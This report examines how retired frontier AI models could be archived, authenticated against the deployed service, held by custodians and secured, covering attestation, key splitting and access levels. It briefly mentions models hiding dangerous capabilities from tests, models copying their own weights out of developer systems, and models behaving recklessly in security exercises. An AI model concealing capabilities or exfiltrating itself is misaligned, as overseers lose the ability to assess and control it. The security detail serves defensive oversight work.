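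*IMMACULATE* also connects the registered model to individual answers. As the server writes an answer, it saves its logits (the scores from which it calculates token probabilities) in a log and gives the user a cryptographic commitment to them. The provider can't change the log afterwards without breaking that commitment. Random audits use the log to check the provider's calculation. The log takes about one kilobyte per token, so 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would fill about ten gigabytes. The provider can delete logs after a set period if nobody requests an audit, so an archive would have to keep a sample for longer.

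### An auditor's certificate

An auditor could open the file on the developer's premises, run it alongside the live service and sign a statement containing its fingerprint. That would rule out a file of zeros within minutes. It would also catch many wrong models if the auditor is competent, independent and able to see the servers that handle real traffic.

A dishonest developer could prepare a special server for the auditors' visit or change the model afterwards. Auditors can make this harder by choosing servers at random and returning unannounced. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so a certificate issued now would still depend partly on trusting the company. They warn that an audit's conclusions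 can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so a certificate for an archive should name the exact model version and the dates it covers.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors and GPUs can run programs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware hashes the program as it loads and signs the result with a key built into the chip. A user can check the signature remotely, a process called attestation.

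*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) notes that attestation of a closed program shows only that "something with this digest is running". That is a serious limit for a user who wants to know whether the program is safe. An archive needs less, because it only has to show that the running file and the archived file are the same.

Imamura describes a suitable arrangement for a language model with secret weights. The program that serves the model is public, so anyone can compute its expected hash and inspect what it does. When the program loads the weights, it hashes them and includes the result in the signed evidence. A tester in 2030 could compare the hash of the weights with the archive's fingerprint.

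*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the link to test results and individual answers. Its system loads the model and a safety test into protected hardware, runs the test, and signs a record of the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. When a user sends a prompt, the reply comes with a signed record linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the earlier score. Users who saved these records could later show which weights had produced a disputed answer.

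The system can also round a model's weights inside the protected hardware and sign the fingerprints from before and after. This would help a custodian, because rounding a model or saving it in a new file format changes its fingerprint. Without a record linking the two files, a later tester couldn't tell an honest conversion from a substitution.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary processors at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. GPUs with built-in protection are much cheaper to use. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a similar model on one NVIDIA H100, turning on this protection reduced throughput by less than 3% when handling 64 requests at once. Neither experiment tested many chips working together, which a frontier model requires.

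Attestation works only if the chip's signing key stays secret, because anyone with the key can forge attestations. Imamura cites an attack, TEE.fail, that extracts such keys by tapping a computer's memory connections with equipment costing under $1,000. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the machines that certify a model. This is hard to arrange for Gemini models running on Google's chips in Google's data centres. A developer could also attest a few servers and send most users to others, so the evidence has to come from ordinary users' traffic.

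Old attestations also stop passing verification when someone discovers a flaw in the hardware, because the manufacturer then revokes its approval of the affected version. Imamura proposes running the certified computation again on repaired hardware, but nobody can do this for the live traffic of a retired service. An archive should record its attestations in a dated public log, so that later testers can at least see which ones existed before the flaw became known.

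Cryptographic proofs of the calculation would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are too slow for routine use. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one such system, zkLLM, handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes up to 15 minutes per proof.

### Weight snapshots taken by the chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for governments to verify that companies follow rules on training large models. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip would pause the work, save the part of the weights in the chip's memory and record its hash. If the moments were predictable, the developer could load false weights just before each snapshot. Later, an inspector could ask the developer for the saved weights that match a hash.

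The developer would also keep a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would use it to check that the described training produces the recorded weights. This would show where an archived checkpoint came from and make it hard to register a model that the developer never trained.

Linking an archive to the service would require the chips to take snapshots of the model's weights while answering users. Shavit suggests in a footnote that the method could cover this. An inspector could then compare the hashes of those snapshots with the matching parts of the archived file, provided the archive had kept the weights in the form the chips used. If 5% of the serving chips ran a different model and every chip had recorded a snapshot, checking 90 random chips would give a 99% chance of finding at least one that ran the different model.

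The method assumes that the developer has declared all its serving chips and has not tampered with them. A developer with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, so Shavit also proposes that inspectors check the chips for physical damage. Chipmakers would have to supply the firmware, and many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

### Matching saved answers

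Outsiders can save a model's answers before it is retired and later compare them with the restored model's answers. This is the only check that doesn't require the developer's cooperation before retirement. *From Models to Services* points out that customers of a closed model lack reference weights, so they can only compare the service with its own past answers. A restored archive would supply those weights, and answers saved in 2026 would become useful evidence of whether they belong to the deployed model.

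Saved answers can be forged, so a developer could dismiss inconvenient ones as fakes. *AEX* (2026) proposes that providers sign each answer together with the request that produced it. The signature would show that the provider sent the answer, but not which model generated it.

The archived model's outputs have to be compared with the deployed model's statistically, because the same weights can produce different text on different machines. The comparison also has to use the original settings. The auditing method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model in 78% of trials and a small temperature change in only 8%, but it flagged a change in reasoning effort in 61%. A mismatch may therefore mean that the tester has the right weights but the wrong settings.

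A dishonest developer could retrain a copy of the model to differ only on a few embarrassing prompts. General samples would probably match, so outsiders should save examples of the behaviour they may later want to investigate. A developer that served two models in rotation could archive just one. Cai and colleagues found that when an 8-bit version of a Llama model supplied a fifth of the answers, the statistical test detected it no better than chance.

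For models that developers have retired without a public fingerprint, an audit or attestation, saved answers are the main independent evidence left. The developer can still register a fingerprint, but that would only stop it from changing the file afterward. Outsiders would have to test the restored model against the saved answers to judge whether the registered file was the deployed model.

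## Who would hold the archive and who could use it

A fingerprint can show that an archived model is genuine, but a custodian still has to store the files, pay for them, decide who may run them and answer for the model's safety and use. By default, the custodian is the developer. OpenAI kept the model responsible for the Hugging Face attack but let nobody run it, so outside investigators had to work from transcripts.

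### An early proposal and a reply

Johnson and Obradovich (2024), in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, call for balancing developers' reasonable interest in restricting outdated models against the value of research across versions. According to vale.rocks, they suggest that a developer bring back an old model on request, with the user paying for access and monitoring. The fee would also deter people without a good reason to use the model. Developers would face no penalties for keeping an outdated model available. Alternatively, a public body or other third party could host many developers' old models more cheaply than each developer could host its own.

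vale.rocks considers these suggestions reasonable but unrealistic. Developers have little incentive to help people run tests that might embarrass them, and the essayist doesn't expect lawmakers to protect old models, many of which lack proper safeguards. Fees would limit access to people with money, and a company could still turn away a journalist working on an exposé.

The objection about incentives is weaker now that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. But a company can keep a model without letting the company's critics test it, so the objection about exclusion still applies. The obvious remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the testers.

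Protection from penalties would need narrow limits. Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor" for testers who act in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly, but warn against leaving nobody liable for harm. A similar rule for archives could protect a developer that lets approved testers run an old model in a closed environment. The rule should not excuse the developer for harm the model caused while it was on sale.

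### What storing and serving cost

Whether users could pay depends on which costs they would cover. The table gives the cost of keeping three copies of the invented model described earlier. Its main weights take up 2.1 terabytes, and its complete snapshot takes up 9.5. The three monthly prices are assumed round numbers, based on what large cloud companies have charged for immediately accessible storage, storage for rarely read files, and archival storage from which files take hours to retrieve.

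| Price per terabyte per month | Weights, 10 years | Weights, 30 years | Complete snapshot, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $23 | $17,400 | $52,200 | $236,000 |
| $4 | $3,000 | $9,100 | $41,000 |
| $1 | $760 | $2,300 | $10,300 |

The proof-of-retention proposal estimates that storing a model for thirty years, including spare copies, would cost $10,000. That is about right for the weights at the middle price or for the complete snapshot at the lowest. At the highest price, storing the weights alone would cost about five times as much. The proposal's broader point that storage costs little compared with training still holds, because even $236,000 is less than a quarter of one percent of a $100 million training run.

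However, the estimate leaves out the staff needed to check the copies, move them to new storage and look after the keys. If this work took a tenth of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, it would add $600,000 over thirty years, more than any figure in the table. A custodian that held dozens of models could spread much of this cost across them.

Keeping the model ready to run is far more expensive, because the weights must stay in the memory of costly chips. At 192 gigabytes per GPU, 2.1 terabytes of weights need at least eleven GPUs. GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so the custodian would need two servers, and the spare memory would hold the text being processed. At an assumed $4 per GPU per hour, sixteen GPUs cost $64 an hour, or about $5.6 million over ten years. That is more than 300 times the highest ten-year storage cost in the table, and it doesn't include the fallback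 model.

It makes more sense to store the model and rent chips when someone needs them, as Johnson and Obradovich suggest. Running the model continuously for four weeks would cost about $43,000. A journalist with a few hundred questions might need only a day, at about $1,500, plus the engineers' time to restore the model. The custodian could also restore the model for one week a year and let several testers split the cost, since a server can process many users' requests together. These prices would exclude some critics, but a small grant fund could cover their costs, though it wouldn't help if the developer refused permission.

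### The possible custodians

The table compares five kinds of custodian, along with public release, which needs no custodian. The entries are judgements about what such institutions can do now.

| Custodian | Independence from the developer | Ability to run the model | Security | Survival | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Best | Usually strong, and no extra copy | Ends with the company or a change of policy | Lowest |
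| Escrow agent | Good, if the contract is strong | Poor | Another copy to protect | Lasts while someone pays | Fees for decades |
| Government institute | Good, but open to political pressure | Good where it already tests models | Can be strong | Depends on mandate and budget | Public money |
| Library or university | Good | Poor for the largest models | Weak for secret weights | Strong record | High, because of security |
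| Shared custody | Good | Depends on who runs it | No party can open the files alone | Can outlast any one party | High, because of coordination |
| Public release | Complete | Anyone with enough hardware | None | Good while people keep copies | None for a custodian |

The developer is the practical choice. It already has the weights, the chips and the people who know how to run the model, and leaving the files where they are avoids creating another copy for thieves to target. However, Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers. The main problem is a conflict of interest. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can refuse the test, delay it or delete the model, and if it runs the test itself, it may see the tester's private questions.

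Software escrow already solves a similar problem. A supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Some agents also check that they can build a working program from the deposit. The strongest case for putting AI models in escrow is that a contract can set the conditions for access before anyone knows what a later test will find.

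An ordinary escrow contract ends with the agent handing over the files, which would be dangerous with frontier weights. An archive's contract should let an approved tester run the model on the agent's own computers, but few agents are likely to have the chips or staff for this. An agent that never tries to restore the model might not discover until years later that the tokenizer is missing.

A government AI institute would be better prepared. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. An institute like this has experienced testers, and its government can give it legal powers and secure buildings. Its main weakness is political, because a later government could close the institute or use its archive to develop cyberweapons. In 2025, the US government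 refocused the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on national security. Developers may also be reluctant to give their weights to a foreign government.

Libraries have the longest experience of keeping material that its producers no longer care about. Under legal deposit, publishers must give copies of their work to a national library. British legal deposit has covered digital publications since 2013, and readers can normally open them only on library premises, much as testers might use a closed model in a secure room. Archivists also know how to decide what to keep. Digital preservation includes maintaining appropriate access to material after its first use, and *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, by Tonkin and Tourte, applies it to AI research. The paper counts the loss of particular versions of proprietary models such as GPT among the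 obstacles to reproducing research.

Legal deposit would need a new law to cover the weights of closed models, because a developer that sells only access to a model has not published its weights. In the United States, the government might also have to pay for the weights. A federal appeals court ruled in *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023) that the government could not demand free copies of a small publisher's books.

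Security is the main weakness of libraries and universities. Hurel and colleagues describe how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, after which the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A library could more safely hold an encrypted copy that it could not decrypt, along with the system prompts, test records and other small files.

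Under shared custody, several institutions hold parts of the key to an encrypted archive. For example, a developer, a government institute and a library could each hold one part, with any two parts enough to open the files. The developer couldn't block a test that the other two support, and no institution could leak the weights alone. If all three parts were necessary, each institution would have a veto. The main risk is deadlock, because institutions may disagree or take months to act. Someone also has to decrypt the model to run it, and while it is decrypted, the weights are only as secure as that party's computers.

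Public release avoids all these negotiations. Anyone can test the model, including critics the developer dislikes, and copies in many countries can survive the failure of any one institution. vale.rocks calls it the best solution for preservation but says companies have little reason to agree, partly because old weights may reveal techniques that newer models still use. The more serious problem is that nobody can undo a release. If a method discovered in 2030 makes the model dangerous, everyone who kept a copy can use that method. Releasing the weights alone would also preserve less of the original product than a well-kept private archive would.

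For the most capable models, it would probably be best for the developer and a library or storage company to each hold a copy. The developer would keep the working copy and run ordinary retests under outside supervision. The second copy would be encrypted, and the other key holders could open it if the developer went out of business, changed owner or refused a test it was obliged to allow. A second copy creates some risk of theft, but without it the archive depends entirely on one company.

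### If the developer goes bankrupt or a rival buys it

| Custodian | The developer goes bankrupt | A rival buys the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights may go to a buyer, or to nobody | The rival controls the files and the access |
| Escrow agent | The copy survives if the fees are prepaid | Access survives if the contract binds the buyer |
| Government institute | The copy survives | The copy survives, though the buyer may contest access |
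| Library or university | The copy survives, but may lack staff to run it | The same, and the buyer may demand its return |
| Shared custody (any two of three) | The other two parties can open the files | The rival gets one part of the key and cannot block the others |
| Public release | The released weights survive | The released weights survive |

A company's promise to keep its models' weights for as long as it exists does not protect them if it goes bankrupt. Whoever takes charge of the company then has to raise money for its creditors. The weights of a recent model may be among the company's most valuable assets, and a buyer might pay more for them if every other copy disappeared. Older weights may have no buyer, and a cloud company may delete them once nobody pays for storage.

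Prepayment would solve part of this problem. When releasing a model, the developer could pay thirty years of storage costs into a trust that its creditors could not reach. The custodian would also need a written licence to use the files. In the United States, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a licensee of intellectual property keep using it, under certain conditions, after the bankrupt owner abandons the contract, and this protection can extend to a related escrow agreement. A custodian that had the files but no licence would be in a weaker legal position.

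An acquisition by a rival is less likely to destroy the files but may change who benefits from hiding them. If the rival sells products built from the old model, it has the same reason as the original developer to avoid an embarrassing retest. If it drops those products, it may see no reason to pay for the archive. A company whose shares are bought generally remains bound by its contracts, but a rival that buys only selected assets may be able to avoid taking on the archive agreement, unless that agreement required the developer to pass the obligation on.

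A rival might also inherit the developer's right to see test results before publication. It could learn which tests outside evaluators use and train its own models on them. The archive agreement should let the other parties review those rights whenever the developer has a new owner.

### How much access a tester needs

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside evaluators. The levels are meant for current models, but they also fit the two kinds of retest.

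| Access level | What the tester can do | Best use in an archive |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, read answers and chains of thought, use helpful-only versions, switch filters on and off | Retest as deployed |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model, change how it samples and see token probabilities | Retest with later methods |
| AL3 | Also read and change internal activations, and train the model towards a goal of the tester's choosing | Retest with later methods, especially a search for hidden behaviour |

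According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried AL3 on a closed model as of January 2026. Evaluators also often have little time. They had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. Charnock and colleagues write that longer tests need more oversight from the developer, can delay a release, and may still be running when the developer changes the model. Only the need for oversight applies to an archived model, so a custodian with enough staff could offer more than 20 days.

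Hurel and colleagues, in a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, rate types of model access against security risks such as theft of the model and stolen passwords. The report had Google's support and drew on workshops with 39 experts. Permission to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, carries the highest risk, while ordinary queries are among the safest. The ratings are expert judgements that the report describes as indicative. They suggest that retesting a model with later methods needs much tighter control than retesting it as it was deployed.

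The report also lists access that stays open after a test ends as a security risk, and recommends login credentials that expire automatically. An archive can follow this recommendation and still keep its files for decades, by giving each tester access for a few weeks and requiring a new approval for every test.

None of these proposals would have developers keep retired models available. Charnock and colleagues come closest. They want evaluators to have sustained access to the same model after newer versions appear, so that others can replicate the results, but they do not make this a requirement of any access level. Hurel and colleagues define testing after deployment as the assessment of models already in use. Brundage and colleagues make eight recommendations for auditing, none of which is to archive old models.

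### How much confidence a retest can give

Brundage and colleagues use four assurance levels to describe how much confidence an audit of a company can justify. They give loose cost estimates and stress that the estimates are uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off | $300,000–600,000 |
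| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals, with all safeguards removable | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs and inspection of hardware | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. Testers using an archive at this level would test the restored model and trust the custodian that it is the right one. At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they have matches the one in service. To do this, they may record a statistical signature of the model's answers. If they save it, later testers can use it to check a restored model.

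The two highest levels depend on watching the company while it trains and serves its models. Nobody can do that for a retired model, so a retest in 2030 would still depend on records made while the model was in use.

Renting chips for four weeks would cost about $43,000, while even the cheapest audit in these estimates costs several times as much. An audit covers more than a single retest, but skilled people would probably be the largest expense in a serious retest too.

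### Who orders the test and who sees the result first

If the developer alone decides which tests go ahead, it can reject the ones it fears. A regulator or court investigating an incident should therefore be able to order a retest, much as the European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models. Other researchers could apply to a panel that neither the developer nor the custodian controls. The panel would ask whether the question could be answered from stored transcripts, what level of access the test needs, and whether the tester can keep dangerous findings secure. It should publish its refusals with reasons, so outsiders can see whether it keeps rejecting critics.

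The custodian's engineers would restore the model and operate the computers, and the tester would choose the questions and score the answers. Brundage and colleagues say a company should not be able to observe or influence an audit's tests, and should not keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent. This is hard to ensure when the developer is also the custodian, because the questions pass through its machines.

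Protected hardware could hide the test questions from the developer and the weights from the tester. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until it works for frontier models, it would be safer to have a government institute or accredited auditor run tests with secret questions.

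Payment can also bias a tester. Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's pay not to depend on the result, but note that the auditor may still soften its findings to win the next contract. They recommend finding alternatives to having the audited company pay. For an archive, developers could contribute to a common fund when they release their models, and the panel could pay testers from it.

Who sees a result first depends on what the tester finds. Suppose a retest in 2030 shows that a model from 2026 can help make a biological weapon, and that a product still on sale uses the same weights. The developer needs to know quickly to block the harmful use. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require testers to report such capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours. The regulator should get the report at the same time, because the developer could keep it quiet if no one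 else had it.

For ordinary findings, the developer should have a fixed period to correct factual errors but no power to veto publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the company's objections and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration. They would give the full audit report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary. If the developer has gone out of business, the regulator and any company still using the model should receive the findings instead.

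## How archived models would be secured

A custodian has to prevent anyone from copying or altering an archived model, and also avoid losing it. These aims can conflict, because security measures that keep thieves out can also lock out the custodian.

### What can go wrong

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. One is to find an extra copy with weaker protection, which is a particular danger for an archive that keeps several copies. Thieves may also get in through a trusted partner. Hurel and colleagues describe how attackers in 2025 stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large volumes of customer data. Attackers could steal and misuse a tester's login to an archive in the same way.

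An insider, such as an engineer who already has permission to restore a model, could copy the weights or run a helpful-only version for private purposes.

An AI agent working on the developer's computers could also copy an archived model from storage. The archived model could copy itself only while someone was running it, because stored weights can't do anything by themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classifies models that copy themselves out of a developer's systems as a kind of insider threat. Many defences against spies would also help against this threat, but the standard's first draft contains no measures specific to it.

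Someone could also alter the weights without stealing them, for example by fine-tuning the archived copy to remove an embarrassing behaviour. Fingerprint checks would reveal this. Finally, the model could be lost through a fire, a failed disk, an unpaid storage bill or a forgotten key. RAND's report covers only theft, so a custodian could follow all its advice and still lose the model.

### Why an archive is easier to protect, and harder

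A live service has to answer requests from the internet at all hours, which RAND names as a major constraint on how far a developer can isolate its weights. An archive can keep its weights on encrypted disks in a vault with no network connection. It could also limit access to a handful of people, whereas the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether a developer must cut that number even to the low tens.

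Archived models are hard to secure because an archive has to protect them for decades, while a developer may serve a model for only a year or two. Over decades, staff leave and manufacturers stop fixing flaws in old hardware. Someone who steals the encrypted files in 2026 can wait for a way to decrypt them, and re-encrypting the archive later would not protect the stolen copy. Cryptographers expect AES-256, a standard cipher for stored files, to withstand even quantum computers, but many older methods of sending keys between sites would not.

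The archive also has to be opened for each retest. While the test runs, the weights are unencrypted in the chips' memory, with operators and perhaps testers nearby. These few weeks are probably the most dangerous for an archive that is otherwise offline.

### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The right-hand column lists some of the measures that matter most for stored weights. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels.

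| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures for stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage only on servers, managed keys, a record of all copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Central storage on dedicated devices, approval by several people |
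| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, no back-up route to a lost key |

Developers have generally not claimed to meet the top security level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic standard that was meant to protect against criminal groups, company insiders and untargeted state hacking. Anthropic expected to need protection later against theft by state-level attackers.

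In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Later work has made it look more attainable. Thiergart and colleagues lead a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan defences against an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their draft standard keeps the weights in enclaves, which are networks with no outside connection, each within a single building. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and large files can leave only on encrypted disks. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

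RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task. It proposes SL5 buildings used only to run trained models and fitted with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND says developers could build them today with proven technologies, but this is a claim about feasibility, since the next step is detailed design and prototyping. RAND also says that fixed software and restricted physical access would limit where such buildings are useful. An archive could accept both limits when retesting a model as it was deployed, but fixed software is a serious obstacle to retesting with later methods, because the tester needs to bring in new programs.

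Banning backup ways to recover a lost key makes sense when the developer can retrain the model or copy it again. But if an archive holds the only copy, losing the key means losing the model.

### Limiting what can leave

Thiergart and colleagues also propose hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Suppose a tester needs 1,000 tokens of text a second, or about four kilobytes. At that rate, copying the invented model's 2.1 terabytes of weights would take more than 16 years, even if nobody noticed the theft.

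RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, and some thought they would severely hamper legitimate work. That objection is weaker for an archive with one tester at a time, but it still applies to testers who study a model's internal activations, which can take up megabytes per token. The testers' software would have to run inside the enclave, where the draft standard bans interactive programming and requires staff to test and sign all code first. An experiment that a researcher would normally adjust every few minutes could take weeks.

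The cap also protects only large files. The invented archive's system prompts, thresholds and settings take up less than 20 megabytes, so a thief could copy them out in under an hour and a half. RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember. A four-week test at the maximum rate the cap allows would release almost ten gigabytes of text, which a thief could use to train an imitation of the model. A custodian therefore also has to check outgoing data and log who requested it.

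### Splitting the key

The custodian can store encrypted copies of the model at several sites, so that a fire at one doesn't destroy every copy. A thief who takes a copy still needs the key, which is split among several holders under shared custody.

Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The custodian chooses two random numbers, here 5 and 3, and uses them to define a curve:

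f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x²

The five holders receive the curve's values at x = 1 to 5, which are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so three holders can work out its value at zero, which is the key. For the first three holders, the calculation is 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. For any two points, every possible key has a curve that fits them. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

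Suppose that over the life of the archive each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A thief with the encrypted files needs at least three shares, and the chance of getting them is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose three or four holders out of five. If each holder also has a 10% chance of losing its share, the same formula with 0.1 and 0.9 gives about a 0.86% chance that three or more shares are lost, which would make the model permanently unrecoverable. A single holder of the whole key would have a 5% chance of theft and a 10% chance of loss, so splitting the key reduces both risks. The table shows why three is a sensible number of shares to require.

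| Shares needed, out of five | Chance of theft | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Real holders would not be fully independent. They might buy the same brand of key-storage device, use the same cloud company or answer to the same government. If they always failed together, five holders would be no safer than one. Suppose each holder's 5% risk of having a share exposed includes a 1% chance of an event that exposes all five. The chance of theft then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. If each holder's 10% risk of losing a share includes a 1% chance of an event that destroys all five, the chance of permanent loss rises from 0.86% to about 1.6%.

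Thiergart and colleagues address a similar problem by requiring two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites. Key holders should likewise differ in their equipment, country and source of funding. The country matters because one court order might apply to every holder there.

The 5% also has to cover the whole period. If it were the annual risk, thieves who kept every share they stole would have about a 93% chance of getting three within thirty years. Holders can prevent thieves from accumulating usable shares by replacing their shares every year with new ones for the same key and destroying the old ones. A thief would then need three shares from the same year. If each replacement also shut out anyone who had broken in, the thirty-year risk would fall to about 3.4%. Annual replacement would also reveal lost shares while enough remained to make new ones.

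These figures cover only the stored key. Whoever combines the shares for a retest could keep a copy of the key or the weights.

### Retests in a sealed environment

Protected hardware with attestation can remove much of this weakness. For an archive, a sealed retest could work like this:

1. The developer, the tester and the key holders inspect the test program and agree which results may leave.
2. The hardware proves that it is running that program.
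3. Three holders send it their shares, encrypted so that only this hardware can read them. The tester sends the questions in the same way.
4. The hardware checks the model's fingerprint, decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the test.
5. It sends the agreed results to the tester and erases everything else.

No person ever has the whole key. The tester doesn't see the weights, and the developer doesn't see the questions.

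*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that many proposals for secure testing protect only the developer's secrets. One requires the developer to read and approve all the tester's code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer that knows the questions could train a model to do badly on a capability test or to behave well on a safety test. The developer could not do this to an archived model with a published fingerprint, but it could train its current models on the questions, which would spoil any comparison between old and new.

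Evidence that sealed tests work is recent. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* called protected hardware the most promising technical way to keep the inputs private, but left open whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which the test took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). But OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the trial used GPT-2 and public biology questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

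A pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August did involve real secrets. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), evaluators ran private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, on the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a protected NVIDIA H100 on Google's cloud. The pilot is much stronger evidence than the GPT-2 trial, but Flash Lite is one of Google's lighter models, and the invented archive's model would need sixteen GPUs working together.

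The hardware also has known weaknesses. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on a separate processor to keep their memory private. Because of physical attacks such as TEE.fail, a sealed machine must still be kept in a guarded room.

Secrecy also makes misuse harder to detect. If only the tester can read the prompts, the custodian can't tell a biology test from an attempt to obtain a weapon recipe. One remedy is to encrypt a log of every prompt and answer and split the key, so that investigators could read the log if several key holders agreed. The custodian would still keep an ordinary record of who opened the archive, when and for what purpose.

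### Whether an old model becomes less dangerous

A stolen model gives a thief less of an advantage once better ones are available. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value after its developer publishes the weights. Much the same is true once someone else publishes a model that can do everything the archived one can. Defences also improve. A 2026 model's skill at finding software flaws is less useful to a thief in 2030 if newer models have already found the flaws it can find and engineers have fixed them.

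Age does much less to reduce the risk from a model's weapons knowledge. Instructions for making a pathogen still work after a newer model can write better ones. If the newer models are closed and refuse such requests, a stolen 2026 model may still be the best help a terrorist group can get. Helpful-only versions remain dangerous for the same reason. Better scaffolds or fine-tuning could also make an archived model more capable than it was at release.

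A custodian should lower its security only when the public can already get the same help with harmful tasks elsewhere, not on a fixed date. To check this, it should compare the archived model's most dangerous version, field by field, with open models from which testers have removed the refusals. The archived model might offer no more help than these in cybersecurity but more in biology, in which case it should stay at the higher security level. If in doubt, the custodian should keep the stronger protection, because it can't undo a theft.

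### The case for destroying a dangerous model

Some models may be too dangerous to keep at all. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this case in *On model weight preservation*, a response to Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its released models. His argument has five steps:

1. Tests before release cannot rule out extremely dangerous capabilities. A capable model might hide them, and people often discover new abilities months after a release.
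2. A developer may therefore learn that a model already in use could help someone build biological weapons, carry out severe cyberattacks or improve itself.
3. It must then be able to shut the model down quickly.
4. While the weights exist, outsiders may steal them, or the model or a related one may copy them out.
5. If the danger is severe enough, it may be unacceptably reckless to run that risk, so the developer should destroy the weights.

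Häggström concludes that a developer should not promise in advance to keep every model, because this situation is plausible.

The first two steps are well supported. Anthropic's own audits missed how recklessly its models could behave in security exercises. The third step justifies ending access immediately, but a developer can do that without deleting the model. OpenAI did this when it encrypted and locked away the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

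The fourth step is true, but the size of the risk depends on how the custodian stores the weights. A reader who replied to Häggström suggested moving the dangerous model to an offline, high-security facility, where researchers could study it until a fixed date for deletion. Deletion would be simple with a split key, because once three of the five holders had destroyed their shares, nobody could open any of the encrypted copies, provided no one had kept the whole key or a decrypted copy.

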